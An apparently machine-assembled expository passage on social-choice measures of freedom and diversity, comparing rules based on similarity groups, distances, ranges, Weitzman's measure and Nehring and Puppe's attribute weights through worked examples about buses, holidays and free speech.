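The same three buses show why the monotonicity axiom has to be so restricted. A simpler principle would be that a new option adds freedom if it is dissimilar to everything already in the set and adds nothing if it is similar to something there. This principle leads to a contradiction. If we start with {8.05}, adding the 8.00 and then the 8.10 makes no difference, because each is similar to the 8.05. So the full set ties with {8.05}. If we start with {8.00}, adding the 8.10 increases freedom because the two are dissimilar, and adding the 8.05 then makes no difference. So the full set ranks above {8.00}. But {8.00} and {8.05} tie because neither offers a choice, so the full set can't tie with one and rank above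 the other.

Pattanaik and Xu's axiom avoids the contradiction, but it can make the same option add more freedom for someone who already has more options. The 8.00 bus adds nothing for a commuter who has only the 8.05, but it adds freedom for another who has both the 8.05 and the 8.10, because it is dissimilar to the 8.10. This conflicts with what Nehring and Puppe take to be a fundamental intuition about diversity, that the larger a set is, the harder it is for a new member to add anything. A defender of the rule could reply that the 8.00 gives the second commuter her first pair of dissimilar departures. But she already had a bus similar to the 8.00, just as the first commuter did, and it is hard to see why having the 8.10 should make that matter less.

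Without transitivity, it can also be hard to work out how many groups a set needs. Suppose we draw a point for each option and a line between any two that are similar. A clique is a collection of points that are all joined to each other. The smallest number of cliques into which we can divide all the points is the graph's clique cover number, which equals g. Richard Karp showed in 1972 that deciding whether a given number of cliques is enough is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a much faster algorithm for 3-SAT, another NP-complete problem, but Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that it does not apply to NP-complete problems in general.

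Some large sets of options are still easy to group. For buses, we can start a group with the earliest departure, add every bus that leaves within five minutes of it, and start a new group with the next bus. Grouping becomes difficult when options resemble one another in many overlapping ways.

### Who decides what is similar

Bossert and colleagues treat similarity as a matter of objective judgement or social norms and do not leave it to the individual chooser. They would count two political parties as similar if the differences between the parties' policies on important issues, such as tax, education, the environment and defence, were very small.

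Someone still has to choose the issues. A voter who cares mainly about animal welfare may see a great difference between two parties that agree on all four issues. If one of them disbands, the number of groups stays the same, so under the rule she has lost no freedom.

Letting each chooser decide which options count as the same is a problem because a diner who cannot tell one red wine from another would have less freedom than a connoisseur with the same wine list. She could also gain freedom by taking a tasting course. Another approach, from work on uncertain future tastes, treats outcomes as the same only when no possible preference ranks one above the other.

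The ranking can also depend on how alike two options must be to count as similar. Suppose one commuter can catch a bus every five minutes from 8.00 to 9.00, which gives her 13 departures. Her neighbour can take a train, a car or a bicycle, no two of which are similar, so he has three groups. Whether she has more groups than he does depends on how far apart two departures can be and still count as similar.

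| Largest gap between similar departures | Groups among the 13 buses | Who has more freedom |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 13 | The bus passenger |
| 5 minutes | 7 | The bus passenger |
| 10 minutes | 5 | The bus passenger |
| 20 minutes | 3 | Neither |
| 30 minutes | 2 | Her neighbour |
| 60 minutes | 1 | Her neighbour |

A ten-minute difference may matter a great deal to someone with a connection to catch but hardly at all to someone who can start work whenever she likes. The cardinality rule has much the same weakness, since its results depend on how we list the options. Pattanaik and Xu's rule at least separates listing the options from deciding which are similar. We can list every bus and then argue openly about which ones are similar, whereas a list with "bus" as a single entry already treats them all as the same.

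### Similarity comes in degrees

However carefully we draw the line, there are only two sides to it. Van Hees points out that a blue train differs less from a red bus than it does from a glass of red wine. If no two of these three are similar, then

{blue train, red bus} ∼ {blue train, red wine},

because each pair needs two groups.

We could try to avoid this by calling the train and the bus similar because both are public transport. The pair with the wine would then rank higher, but the train and the bus together would tie with the train alone and with two buses that differ only in colour. A pair of options forms either one group or two, so the rule has only two ranks for pairs. We have at least three kinds of pair to distinguish: two buses of different colours, a bus and a train, and a train and a glass of wine. However we define similarity, at least two of these will tie. Bossert and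 colleagues acknowledge that a yes-or-no relation is a severe constraint for this reason.

The problem is worst when no two options are similar, because every option then forms its own group, g(A) equals |A|, and the rule becomes the cardinality rule again. Only single-member sets have members that are all similar to one another, so monotonicity reduces to {x, y} ≻ {x}, the strict monotonicity of 1990. Adding a new option always raises the number of groups, so the proviso in composition consistency excludes nothing, and adding the same option to two sets preserves their order. For van Hees, the objection to counting options also returns, since some dissimilar options are still much closer than others. He finds a related fault in two rankings that Bavetta and Del Seta proposed in 2001, which depend on whether options differ but not on how much.

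The rule has the advantage of needing very little information, as Nehring and Puppe note. With 20 options there are 190 pairs, and each pair only has to be judged similar or not. People who disagree about exactly how different a train is from a bus may still agree that two cars of different colours are similar and that a car and a train are not. The rule is adequate when nearly every pair of options on a menu is either almost identical or plainly different, as in the original example of the train and the cars.

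For other menus, we need to know more about each pair of options than whether they are similar. Bervoets and Gravel (2006), in *Appraising Diversity with an Ordinal Notion of Similarity*, call this yes-or-no notion "rather crude", but also a very interesting first step. They instead rank all pairs of options from most to least dissimilar, while van Hees assigns each pair a numerical distance.

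## Ranking sets by the distances between options

A yes-or-no judgement of similarity cannot express that a train is more like a bus than like a glass of wine, but a number for each pair of options can. A distance function d gives such a number, larger for more dissimilar pairs, and meets these conditions for all options x, y and z:

- d(x, x) = 0, and d(x, y) > 0 if x and y are different;
- d(x, y) = d(y, x);
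- d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z).

The last condition, the triangle inequality, means that a detour through another option is never shorter than the direct route. The number of minutes between two bus departures meets all the conditions.

Bossert and colleagues want distances to form a ratio scale, on which only the unit is arbitrary, as with lengths in metres or feet. On such a scale, it is meaningful to say that a train is ten times as far from a red car as a blue car is. A clock can measure the time between departures, but somebody has to judge the distance between a train and a car. Van Hees takes the distances as given.

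Pairs are easy to rank once we know the distances between options. If the two cars are 1 apart and the train is 10 from each of them, {train, red car} ranks above {blue car, red car}. Larger sets are harder to rank because they contain several distances (three for three options, 45 for ten), and we have to decide how to combine them.

### The range of a set

One way to avoid combining the distances is to look only at how far a set stretches. Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of choice*, treats options as points in a space with one dimension for each measurable feature, and compares sets by their convex hulls. A set's convex hull is the smallest region that contains all its points and the straight line between any two points in the region. On a line, it is the stretch from the lowest point to the highest, and for three points in a plane, it is the triangle with those corners. Set A offers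 at least as much freedom as set B if we can fit B's hull inside A's by sliding it and flipping it along the axes.

Her axioms are that sliding or flipping a whole set does not change how much freedom it offers, and that a new option adds freedom if it lies outside the hull and adds nothing if it lies inside. She proves that, among reflexive and transitive rankings of the pairs her rule can compare, only her rule satisfies these axioms.

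The rule can rank any two sets on a line by their length, but it cannot rank some pairs of sets in a plane. Suppose we describe journeys by time and fare. One commuter's journeys all cost £3 and take between 20 and 60 minutes. Her neighbour's all take 20 minutes and cost between £3 and £13. One hull is a horizontal line and the other a vertical one, so neither fits inside the other. Rotating one of them would make them comparable, but would treat a certain number of minutes as equal to a pound. Klemisch-Ahlert does not allow rotation, because some dimensions may matter more to freedom than others.

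Rosenbaum (2000), in *On Measuring Freedom*, also thinks of freedom as the range of actions open to a person. According to van Hees, Rosenbaum's rule ranks sets by the largest distance between any two of their options, which Nehring and Puppe call the diameter. The rule can rank any two sets but is less sensitive to their shape. Adding the point (5, 5) to the set {(0, 0), (10, 0)} expands the hull from a line segment to a triangle, but the largest distance is still 10.

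Van Hees tests both rules on freedom of speech. Suppose political opinions can be placed on a scale from 0 on the far left to 10 on the far right. One state permits all eleven positions, and another permits only 0 and 10. The hulls are the same and so are the largest distances, so under both rules the citizens of the two states have equal freedom of speech. A third state that permits everything except position 10 has a range of only 9, so its citizens count as less free than those who may express only the two extremes. Van Hees points out that many Western countries roughly fit this description.

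According to van Hees, Rosenbaum accepted that such cases were a problem and considered taking the number of options into account as well. Klemisch-Ahlert had discussed the example and did not think it a problem. She admits that the number of places inside a boundary has some influence on freedom of movement. For free speech, she holds that the extreme opinions people may express mainly determine how much freedom they have, and that also allowing them to express the ordinary opinions in between does not increase it.

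Her reply is more plausible as a claim about evidence. A government that tolerates extremists will usually tolerate moderates, so if extremists are allowed to speak, we can infer that moderates probably are too. But that inference fails in van Hees's example, because the government has silenced everyone in the middle.

Klemisch-Ahlert also gives a general reason for using convex hulls. Someone who can choose only 0 or 10 but chooses many times can bring her average close to any number in between, and a lottery over 0 and 10 can have any expected result in between. This argument makes sense for quantities such as food or income. It doesn't work for a columnist who may write only for the far left or the far right, because alternating between them every week is not the same as arguing for a moderate position. Klemisch-Ahlert concedes that the separate choices matter less when only the total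 counts.

She then combines range with number in three ways. Here is how they deal with the two speech cases.

| Rule | All eleven positions, or only the extremes? | All but position 10, or only the extremes? |
|---|---|---|
| Range alone | Tie | Only the extremes |
| Range and number must agree | All eleven | No ranking |
| Number first, with range to break ties | All eleven | All but position 10 |
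| Range first, with number to break ties | All eleven | Only the extremes |

Every combination gives the right result in the original case. But if the number of options is compared first, three buses that leave within the same minute offer more freedom than a bus and a train. If range is compared first, two opinions 10.1 apart offer more freedom than a hundred opinions spread over a range of 10. Klemisch-Ahlert thought that any finer trade-off would have to depend on the details of a particular choice problem.

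### What a new option adds

Van Hees starts instead from the independence axiom, which failed in the example of the train and the two cars, and lets the effect of an addition depend on distance. Let D(A, x) be the distance between a set A and a new option x, in a sense still to be settled. Under his axiom of restricted independence, for any x outside both A and B,

- if A ∼ B, then A ∪ {x} ≽ B ∪ {x} if and only if D(A, x) ≥ D(B, x);
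- if A ≻ B and D(A, x) ≥ D(B, x), then A ∪ {x} ≻ B ∪ {x}.

This gives the right answer about the cars. It also shows that counting options means treating them all as equally far apart, since the cardinality rule satisfies the axiom only when they are.

The most familiar definition of D(A, x) is the distance from x to the nearest member of A. Van Hees proves that, under this definition, no ranking can satisfy both restricted independence and indifference between no-choice situations if there are four options at equal intervals along a line. An example is holidays in Greece of one, two, three and four weeks, which we can write as 1, 2, 3 and 4.

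We start from {1} ∼ {4}, since neither set offers a choice. We add the three-week holiday to both. It is two weeks away from {1} and one week away from {4}, so

{1, 3} ≻ {3, 4}.

Next, we add the two-week holiday. It is one week away from the nearest member of each set, so the strict ranking survives:

{1, 2, 3} ≻ {2, 3, 4}.

Now we go back to {1} ∼ {4} and add the same two holidays in the opposite order. The two-week holiday is one week from {1} and two weeks from {4}, so {2, 4} ≻ {1, 2}. The three-week holiday is one week from the nearest member of each of these, so

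{2, 3, 4} ≻ {1, 2, 3}.

The axioms rank {1, 2, 3} both above and below {2, 3, 4}. The proof uses neither transitivity nor completeness, so giving up either property would not remove the contradiction.

The trouble is that the total depends on the order in which we add the options. If we build {2, 3, 4} from {4} by adding 3 and then 2, each new holiday is one week from its nearest neighbour, and the distances add up to 2. If we add 2 first and then 3, they add up to 3. Nehring and Puppe report that the economist Martin Weitzman noticed the same problem when he tried to build up a measure of diversity this way. He showed that the total is independent of the order only if, among any three options, the two largest distances are equal. Distances in an evolutionary tree have this property, but the distances between three holidays of different lengths never do, because the largest is the sum of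 the other two.

Giving up indifference between no-choice situations does not help much either. Another of Van Hees's axioms compares two additions to the same set: A ∪ {x} ≽ A ∪ {y} if and only if D(A, x) ≥ D(A, y). If D is the distance to the nearest option in A, no transitive ranking satisfies even this axiom alone. Holidays 2 and 3 are both one week from {1, 4}, so {1, 2, 4} ∼ {1, 3, 4}. Holiday 1 is farther from {3, 4} than holiday 2 is, so {1, 3, 4} ≻ {2, 3, 4}. By transitivity, {1, 2, 4} ≻ {2, 3, 4}. But holidays 1 and 3 are both one week from {2, 4}, so the axiom also requires {1, 2, 4} ∼ {2, 3, 4}.

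### Other distances between an option and a set

Distance to the nearest member may be the wrong measure of how much an option adds to a set. Suppose a set contains 0 and 10, and we can add 5 or 14. The nearest member is at a distance of 5 from the first option and only 4 from the second, so this measure favors adding 5. Yet 14 lies outside the range the set already covers, which might lead us to use the distance to the farthest member instead.

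The same four holidays rule this out. Starting from {2} ∼ {3}, adding 1 gives {1, 3} ≻ {1, 2}. The four-week holiday is three weeks from the farthest member of each set, so adding it gives {1, 3, 4} ≻ {1, 2, 4}. Adding 4 first and then 1 gives the opposite ranking, {1, 2, 4} ≻ {1, 3, 4}.

A weighted mixture of the nearest and farthest distances fails, although it looks more promising because it takes account of both. Van Hees shows this with five holidays, lasting one to five weeks, and a slightly stronger axiom that covers adding one option to A and a different one to B. Adding the options in one order makes {1, 2, 4, 5} tie with {1, 2, 3, 5}, but adding them in another order ranks {1, 2, 4, 5} higher. The result holds for any mixture that gives some weight to both distances.

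Van Hees traces all these failures to the fact that each definition uses only the distance from the new option to one or two members of the set. Under the mixture, 2 is as far from {1, 4} as 3 is from {2, 5}, because in both cases the nearest member is one week away and the farthest is two. The axiom therefore treats the two additions as equal, although they would have been unequal if the five-week holiday had first been added to {1, 4} and the one-week holiday to {2, 5}.

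### Averages and sums

The contradictions disappear if we define D(A, x) as the sum of the distances from x to every member of A, and rank sets by the sum of all the distances between their options. Adding x to A then raises the set's score by D(A, x), regardless of the order in which options are added. The ranking therefore satisfies indifference between no-choice situations and all three of van Hees's axioms about additions.

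But the ranking is a bad one. Suppose a commuter has buses at 8.00 and 8.10, which we write as 0 and 10, and the company offers her one more. A bus at 8.05 gives {0, 5, 10}, with a score of

5 + 5 + 10 = 20.

A bus that leaves six seconds before the 8.00, at −0.1, gives {−0.1, 0, 10}, with a score of

0.1 + 10 + 10.1 = 20.2.

So the near-duplicate of the 8.00 adds more freedom than a bus halfway between the two she has. This holds however close to 8.00 the extra bus leaves, as long as it leaves earlier. Average distance gives the same result, since a bus leaving 0.1 minutes before 8.00 is on average 5.1 minutes from the other two, while a bus at 8.05 is on average 5 minutes from them.

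With more options, the summed rule ranks sets higher when their options cluster at both ends. The set {0, 0.1, 9.9, 10} scores 39.8, while {0, 3, 7, 10} scores 34, even though its four departures are spread more evenly over the same ten minutes.

Van Hees turns the objection into an axiom, which he calls insensitivity to small differences. It says that there are two distances, one small and one large, such that adding an option within the small distance of an option already in the set never adds more freedom than adding one at least the large distance from every option in the set. If we count 0.1 as small and 5 as large, the bus at 8.05 must add at least as much freedom as the one at −0.1. The axiom about two additions to the same set implies the opposite, whether we sum or average the distances, so no ranking satisfies both axioms.

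The last repair adds the nearest distance to the sum, to reward an option for being unlike all the others. With equal weights, this fixes the example, since the 8.05 bus scores 5 + 10 = 15 and the early bus scores 0.1 + 10.2 = 10.3. But the sum grows with the size of the set, so it can outweigh the nearest distance in larger sets. If the set is {0, 5, 15, 20}, adding 10 scores 5 + 30 = 35, while adding −0.1 scores 0.1 + 40.4 = 40.5. Van Hees proves that whatever weights we choose, some larger set produces the same contradiction.

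Nehring and Puppe make a related objection to dividing the total distance by the number of options. By that measure, {0, 10} scores 10/2 = 5. If we add an option at 0.001, the total distance is 20, so the score is 20/3, or about 6.7. The score stays there as we move the new option towards 0, then drops to 5 when the two options become the same. A measure without such jumps is continuous, and *Measuring Diversity* (2024) includes continuity among the properties it uses to evaluate measures of this kind.

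These results do not show that distance is irrelevant to freedom. Van Hees assumes that we can state the value of adding any option to a set in terms of a single distance between that option and the set. A measure that drops this assumption may still succeed.

### Removing one option at a time

In *The Measurement of Diversity*, Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu (2001) rank sets by removing options from them rather than adding options. They present this as a ranking by diversity, and do not require the distances between options to satisfy the triangle inequality.

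For each option in a set, we list its distances to the others, from smallest to largest. We compare the lists by their smallest entries, then by the next smallest if those tie, and so on. We remove the option with the lowest list and record its distance to the nearest option that remains. We then make new lists for the remaining options and repeat until only one is left. The set's score is the sum of the recorded distances.

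Their example has four options, x, y, z and w, with these distances:

d(x, z) = 1, d(x, y) = d(x, w) = d(y, w) = 2, d(y, z) = 3, d(z, w) = 4.

| Option | Distances to the others |
|---|---|
| x | 1, 2, 2 |
| y | 2, 2, 3 |
| z | 1, 3, 4 |
| w | 2, 2, 4 |

Both x and z have a neighbour at distance 1, but the next entry is 2 for x and 3 for z, so we remove x and record 1. Among the remaining options, the lists are (2, 3) for y, (3, 4) for z and (2, 4) for w. We remove y and record 2. Only z and w are left, and we record 4 whichever we remove. The score is 1 + 2 + 4 = 7.

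The procedure avoids the flaw in the summed rule because it counts a near-duplicate only once, at its distance from its closest neighbour. The set {−0.1, 0, 10} scores 0.1 + 10.1 = 10.2, below the 5 + 10 = 15 of {0, 5, 10}. The procedure also does well on the free speech example, where the two extremes score 10 and the ten positions from 0 to 9 score at least 17. The two end positions are removed last and add 9, and each of the eight positions between them adds at least 1.

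Bossert and colleagues derive the ordering from three axioms.

- Simple monotonicity: {x, y} ≽ {z, w} if and only if d(x, y) ≥ d(z, w).
- Independence: suppose x would be the first option to go from A ∪ {x}, y would be the first to go from B ∪ {y}, and x is as far from its nearest neighbour in A as y is from its nearest neighbour in B. Then A ≽ B if and only if A ∪ {x} ≽ B ∪ {y}.
- Link indifference: suppose u is no farther from z or from w than they are from each other. If d(x, y) equals d(z, w) plus the distance from u to the nearer of z and w, then {x, y} ∼ {z, w, u}.

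For instance, link indifference makes {0, 5, 10} tie with {0, 15}, because 10 + 5 = 15. This axiom is the main reason the ranking takes the form of a sum. It lets us replace three options with two that are farther apart, and by repeating this we can reduce any set to a pair whose distance equals the set's score. We then rank the pairs by simple monotonicity. The theorem also requires enough options that pairs and triples with the required distances always exist.

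The independence axiom is weak enough to avoid van Hees's contradiction. His proof adds the two-week holiday to {1, 3} and to {3, 4}. In {1, 2, 3}, the two-week holiday has the lowest list, so it would be the first option removed. In {2, 3, 4}, the three-week holiday would be removed first, so the axiom does not apply and the proof cannot continue. Both sets score 1 + 2 = 3, so they tie, as one would expect of mirror images.

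However, the procedure does not always give a definite answer, because the result can depend on which option we remove when several tie for the lowest list. Bossert and colleagues write that this choice does not matter, but the following five options are a counterexample.

| | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 11 | 15 | 20 |
| b | | 20 | 15 | 11 |
| c | | | 12 | 18 |
| d | | | | 19 |

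Options a and b both have the list 10, 11, 15, 20. If we remove a, the recorded distances are 10, 11, 12 and 19, which add up to 52. If we remove b, they are 10, 11, 15 and 20, which add up to 56. This difference affects the theorem too, because the independence axiom covers both removals. The five options would have to tie with a pair 52 apart and also with a pair 56 apart, but simple monotonicity ranks one of these pairs above the other. If X contains five options like these, no ordering satisfies all three axioms.

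### Is it Weitzman's measure?

Bossert and colleagues state that their ordering is the same as one Weitzman (1992) proposed in *On Diversity*, and offer their axioms as a further justification of his approach. Van Hees, Nehring and Puppe, and Bervoets and Gravel repeat the connection.

Weitzman's measure V gives every single-option set a value of 0. For a larger set, we consider removing each option in turn, and we take whichever removal gives the largest total:

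V(A) = the maximum, over all a in A, of V(A without a) + d(a, A without a),

where the last term is the distance from a to its nearest neighbour in the rest of A. Bossert and colleagues always remove the option with the lowest list, whereas Weitzman looks ahead to find the best order of removal.

For their four-option example, both methods give 7. They also agree on every set of three options or fewer. But take five points on a line, {0, 1, 2, 3, 4}. The point 2 has the lowest list (1, 1, 2, 2), so Bossert and colleagues remove it first. They then remove 1 (or 3, which gives the same result) and the neighbour of the end point that still has one, and finish with {0, 4}. Their score is

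1 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 7.

Under Weitzman's formula, it is better to keep the middle point for longer. We remove 1 and then 3, recording 1 each time, which leaves {0, 2, 4}. Removing 2 now records 2, and the last pair records 4:

1 + 1 + 2 + 4 = 8.

No other order gives more than 8, so the two measures are different.

The mistake in the proof of equivalence is the inference that removing the option with the lowest list leaves at least as diverse a set as removing its nearest neighbour would. In this example, removing 2 leaves {0, 1, 3, 4}, which scores 6, but removing its neighbour 1 leaves {0, 2, 3, 4}, which scores 7.

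The removal procedure and Weitzman's measure produce different rankings as well as different scores. A pair of options 7.5 apart ranks above the five points by the removal procedure and below them by Weitzman's measure. The axioms do not support Weitzman's ranking either, because it violates independence. His measure gives both {0, 1, 3, 4} and {0, 6} a value of 6. Adding 2 to the first set and 1 to the second meets all the conditions of the axiom, but the values become 8 and 7 instead of staying equal.

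Weitzman's measure has the better claim to be a ranking of freedom, because adding an option always raises the value of a set. By definition, the increase is at least the option's distance from its nearest neighbour in the set. Under the ordering of Bossert and colleagues, an added option can leave the score unchanged, although van Hees says otherwise. For example, {0, 1, 2, 4} scores 7, and adding 3 doesn't change that score.

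Adding an option can even lower the score. Suppose buses leave at 8:00, 8:07, 8:11, 8:15, 8:21 and 8:27, and the company adds one at 8:16.

| Departures | Removed, in order | Distances recorded | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 7, 11, 15, 21, 27 | 11, 21, 7, 15, then an end | 4, 6, 7, 12, 27 | 56 |
| 0, 7, 11, 15, 16, 21, 27 | 15, 11, 21, 7, 16, then an end | 1, 4, 5, 7, 11, 27 | 55 |

The new bus replaces the 8.15 in the later rounds. It is a minute closer to both the 8.21 and the 8.27, so the procedure gains 1 and loses 2. A passenger could ignore the new bus and still have every choice she had before, so it is hard to accept that she has less freedom or even a less diverse timetable.

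For three options, Weitzman's measure equals the largest distance plus the smallest, so the middle distance has no effect. A set with distances 4, 6 and 10 therefore ties with one whose distances are 4, 10 and 10. *An axiomatic approach to diversity* (2011) gives another pair of three-option sets that the measure cannot separate, each with a value of 30. The removal procedure agrees with Weitzman's measure on sets of this size, so it cannot separate these pairs either. Nehring and Puppe raise a different objection, that under Weitzman's measure an option can add more to a larger set than to a smaller one, as it can when groups of similar options are counted.

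### Using only comparisons

All the measures that add up distances require us to know how many times farther apart one pair of options is than another. Bervoets and Gravel doubt that we often know this. Most biologists would agree that a chimpanzee and a bee differ more than a trout and a salmon, but they would probably not agree that the difference is exactly twice as great. Bervoets and Gravel therefore assume only that we can rank pairs of options from most to least dissimilar, allowing ties.

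They propose three axioms. The first ranks two-option sets by how dissimilar their members are. The second says that a set is at least as diverse as any of its subsets. The third concerns a set A and three sets B, C and D that have no options in common. If A is at least as diverse as each of B ∪ C, B ∪ D and C ∪ D, then A is at least as diverse as B ∪ C ∪ D. The same holds with "strictly more diverse than" in place of "at least as diverse as" throughout.

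Only one transitive ranking satisfies these axioms, namely the one that compares sets by their most dissimilar pair. If we do have numerical distances, this is Rosenbaum's rule again. Bervoets and Gravel illustrate it with four ways of travelling between two cities, whose pairs they rank as follows, from most to least dissimilar:

1. foot and train
2. car and foot
3. bicycle and train
4. bicycle and car
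5. car and train
6. bicycle and foot

The set {foot, train} ranks above {bicycle, car, train}, which they find reasonable. But it also ties with the full set of four options. They admit that this tie, another form of the free-speech problem, is counterintuitive.

The problem comes from the axiom about three sets. Suppose w and z are 7 apart, w and y are 5 apart, and x is 3 from both w and y. The pair {w, z} is more diverse than {w, y}, {w, x} or {x, y}, so by the axiom it must be more diverse than {w, x, y}. But adding up distances ranks {w, x, y} higher, with 5 + 3 + 3 = 11 against 7. Under the axiom, several moderate differences cannot outweigh one large difference, so anyone who thinks they sometimes can should reject it.

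Bervoets and Gravel suggest a refinement that breaks ties by comparing the next most dissimilar pair, then the next, and so on. The full set of four then ranks above {foot, train}, and permitting every opinion ranks above permitting only the extremes. But {foot, train} still ranks above {bicycle, car, train}, however many options we add to the larger set, as long as no pair in it is as dissimilar as foot and train. Similarly, a country that permits every opinion except position 10 still ranks below one that permits only the extremes.

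Nehring and Puppe conclude that a rule needs numerical distances to balance the number of differences between options against the size of those differences. Bervoets and Gravel would like a ranking that adds up numbers assigned to pairs of options but, like Bossert and colleagues, they leave open which axioms would justify one. Bervoets and Gravel also doubt that a set's diversity must always depend on the dissimilarity between pairs of its options.

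## Ranking sets by the attributes their options have

A red car adds little diversity to a set that already contains a blue one, because the two share almost all their attributes. Nehring and Puppe (2002), in *A Theory of Diversity*, base a measure of diversity on this idea. They list the attributes that matter, such as being a car or being red, and give each one a weight. The diversity of a set is the total weight of the attributes that at least one of its options has. Their main examples are biological species, but the method works for options of any kind.

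We represent an attribute by the set of options that have it. If X is {red car, blue car, train}, the attribute "is a car" is the set {red car, blue car}. Each attribute A has a weight λ_A, which may be zero but not negative. Then

v(S) = Σ λ_A, summed over every attribute A with A ∩ S ≠ ∅.

Suppose "is a car" and "is a train" each have a weight of 3, "is red" and "is blue" each have a weight of 0.5, and the train has no particular colour.

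| Set | Attributes present | Score |
|---|---|---|
| {train} | train | 3 |
| {red car} | car, red | 3.5 |
| {blue car} | car, blue | 3.5 |
| {red car, blue car} | car, red, blue | 4 |
| {train, red car} | train, car, red | 6.5 |
| {train, blue car} | train, car, blue | 6.5 |
| All three | train, car, red, blue | 7 |

The two cars score only 4 because "is a car" counts once. The train and the red car score 6.5. Both sets contain the red car, so they differ only in that one adds "is a train" and the other adds "is blue". Anyone who uses these four attributes and thinks that a train and a car offer more variety than two cars must give more weight to being a train than to being blue.

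The earlier count of places a traveller can reach works in the same way, with each place as an attribute of weight 1.

### Dissimilarity and diminishing contributions

The last section started from distances between options. Here we can derive them. The dissimilarity of x from y is what x adds when y is the only other option:

d(x, y) = v({x, y}) − v({y}).

The distance d(x, y) equals the total weight of the attributes that x has and y lacks. The red car is 0.5 from the blue car and 3.5 from the train, but the train is only 3 from the red car, so d need not be symmetric. It is symmetric exactly when all single-option sets have the same score. Indifference between no-choice situations requires the same condition. In the example, giving the train its own colour with a weight of 0.5 would satisfy it.

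The triangle inequality always holds, because any attribute that x has and z lacks counts towards d(x, y) if y lacks it and towards d(y, z) if y has it.

When we add an option x to a set S, the score rises by the total weight of the attributes that x has and nothing in S has. As S grows, more of x's attributes may already be present in S, so the contribution of x can fall but never rise. This property is called submodularity. For example, the red car adds 3.5 to {train}, 0.5 to {blue car} and 0.5 to {train, blue car}.

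Counting groups of similar options violates this condition, as we saw with the 8.00 bus, so no attributes with non-negative weights can reproduce the resulting ranking. Van Hees's contradictions do not arise here, because an option's contribution no longer has to follow from its distances to the members of the set.

### Recovering the weights

If we know the score of every set, we can work out the weights of the attributes. In the example, all three options together score 7. Without the red car the score is 6.5, so the attributes that only the red car has must weigh 0.5 in total. The same is true of the blue car. The train alone scores 3, which is 4 less than the full set. The attributes that only one of the cars has account for 1 of this difference, so the other 3 must come from attributes that both cars have and the train lacks.

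Nehring and Puppe (2003), in *Diversity and dissimilarity in lines and hierarchies*, state the general formula, known as conjugate Moebius inversion:

λ_A = Σ (−1)^(|A \ S| + 1) · v(X \ S), summed over every subset S of A.

Here A \ S means the members of A that are not in S. For A = {red car, blue car}, the formula gives −7 + 6.5 + 6.5 − 3 = 3.

Any function v with v(∅) = 0 has exactly one set of weights, but some of them may be negative. They are all non-negative if and only if v is monotone, so that adding options never lowers the score, and totally submodular. For two sets S and T, total submodularity requires

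v(S ∩ T) ≤ v(S) + v(T) − v(S ∪ T).

The right-hand side is the weight of the attributes that occur in both sets. If an option belongs to both sets, its attributes occur in both, so the left-hand side cannot be larger. For two sets, this condition is the same as diminishing contributions. Total submodularity is more demanding because it imposes the corresponding condition on any number of sets.

Suppose each of three options scores 1 alone, each pair scores 2, and all three together score 2. Adding an option never lowers the score, and contributions diminish, but the formula gives a weight of −1 to the attribute that all three share. Scores of 2, 3 and 3 would rank the sets in the same order with non-negative weights of 1 for each attribute shared by exactly two options and 0 for every other attribute. Whether v qualifies therefore depends on the scores, not only on the ranking they produce.

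Nehring and Puppe interpret the scores through preferences between gambles whose prizes are sets. With the weights in the example, having the train and the red car for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with a five-in-six chance of all three options and a one-in-six chance of only the two cars. The weights are non-negative if and only if one gamble is at least as good as another whenever every attribute is at least as likely to be present under the first.

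### When comparing pairs is enough

With 20 options there are 1,048,575 possible attributes, one for each non-empty set of options, but at most 380 dissimilarities. Determining v would take much less work if the dissimilarities were enough.

The dissimilarities between pairs of options are enough to determine a set's diversity if the attributes form a hierarchy. This means that for any two attributes, either no option has both or every option with one also has the other. The attributes in the table form a hierarchy, since every red option is a car and no train is a car. Nehring and Puppe prove that the relevant attributes form a hierarchy if and only if adding an option to a set always increases its diversity by exactly the option's dissimilarity from the nearest member. So this rule, which gave contradictory results for holidays of one to four weeks, is correct when the options form a family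 tree.

Dissimilarities are also enough if we can arrange the options in a line so that every attribute covers an unbroken stretch of it. A bicycle, an electric bicycle and a moped fit this description, because the first two have pedals and the last two have motors. These attributes overlap without either containing the other, so they do not form a hierarchy. If x₁, x₂, …, xₘ are the members of S in order along the line, then

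v(S) = v({x₁}) + d(x₂, x₁) + d(x₃, x₂) + … + d(xₘ, xₘ₋₁).

This allows a better treatment of the free-speech example. Suppose a set's score depends only on the gaps between its members, not on where the set lies on the line. Nehring and Puppe show that d must then be a concave function of ordinary distance, meaning that each further step between two options adds no more to their dissimilarity than the step before. The square root is one such function. If a single permitted opinion scores 4, the three states compare as follows.

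| Permitted positions | Score |
|---|---|
| All eleven, from 0 to 10 | 4 + 10 = 14 |
| All but position 10 | 4 + 9 = 13 |
| Only 0 and 10 | 4 + √10 ≈ 7.2 |

Most people would expect this order, but neither the range of a set nor its most dissimilar pair produced it. For a commuter who already has buses at 8.00 and 8.10, the square root also ranks adding one at 8.05 above adding a near-duplicate of the 8.00. But the result depends on the curve, because with ordinary distance instead of its square root, the gaps would always add up to the range, and the two extremes would again tie with all eleven positions.

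Attributes are acyclic if there is no ring of three or more options in which each pair of neighbours shares an attribute that no other option in the ring has. Hierarchies and lines are both acyclic. Nehring and Puppe prove that, under a mild technical condition, acyclic attributes are the only ones for which the scores of single options and the dissimilarities between pairs always determine the score of every set, and greater dissimilarity never lowers that score.

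A problem can arise with just three options when each pair shares a different attribute. One commuter can take a bus, which is cheap and dry, a bicycle, which is cheap and quick, or a taxi, which is quick and dry. Another can choose from three cheap buses, one passing a supermarket, one a gym and one a library. Every attribute has a weight of 1.

| | Bus, bicycle and taxi | Three buses |
|---|---|---|
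| Each option alone | 2 | 2 |
| Dissimilarity of each pair | 1 | 1 |
| Any two options | 3 | 3 |
| All three options | 3 | 4 |

Any two of the first commuter's options include everything the third would add, whereas the second commuter's third bus adds a new stop. Any formula that uses only the scores of single options and the distances between pairs gives both sets the same value.

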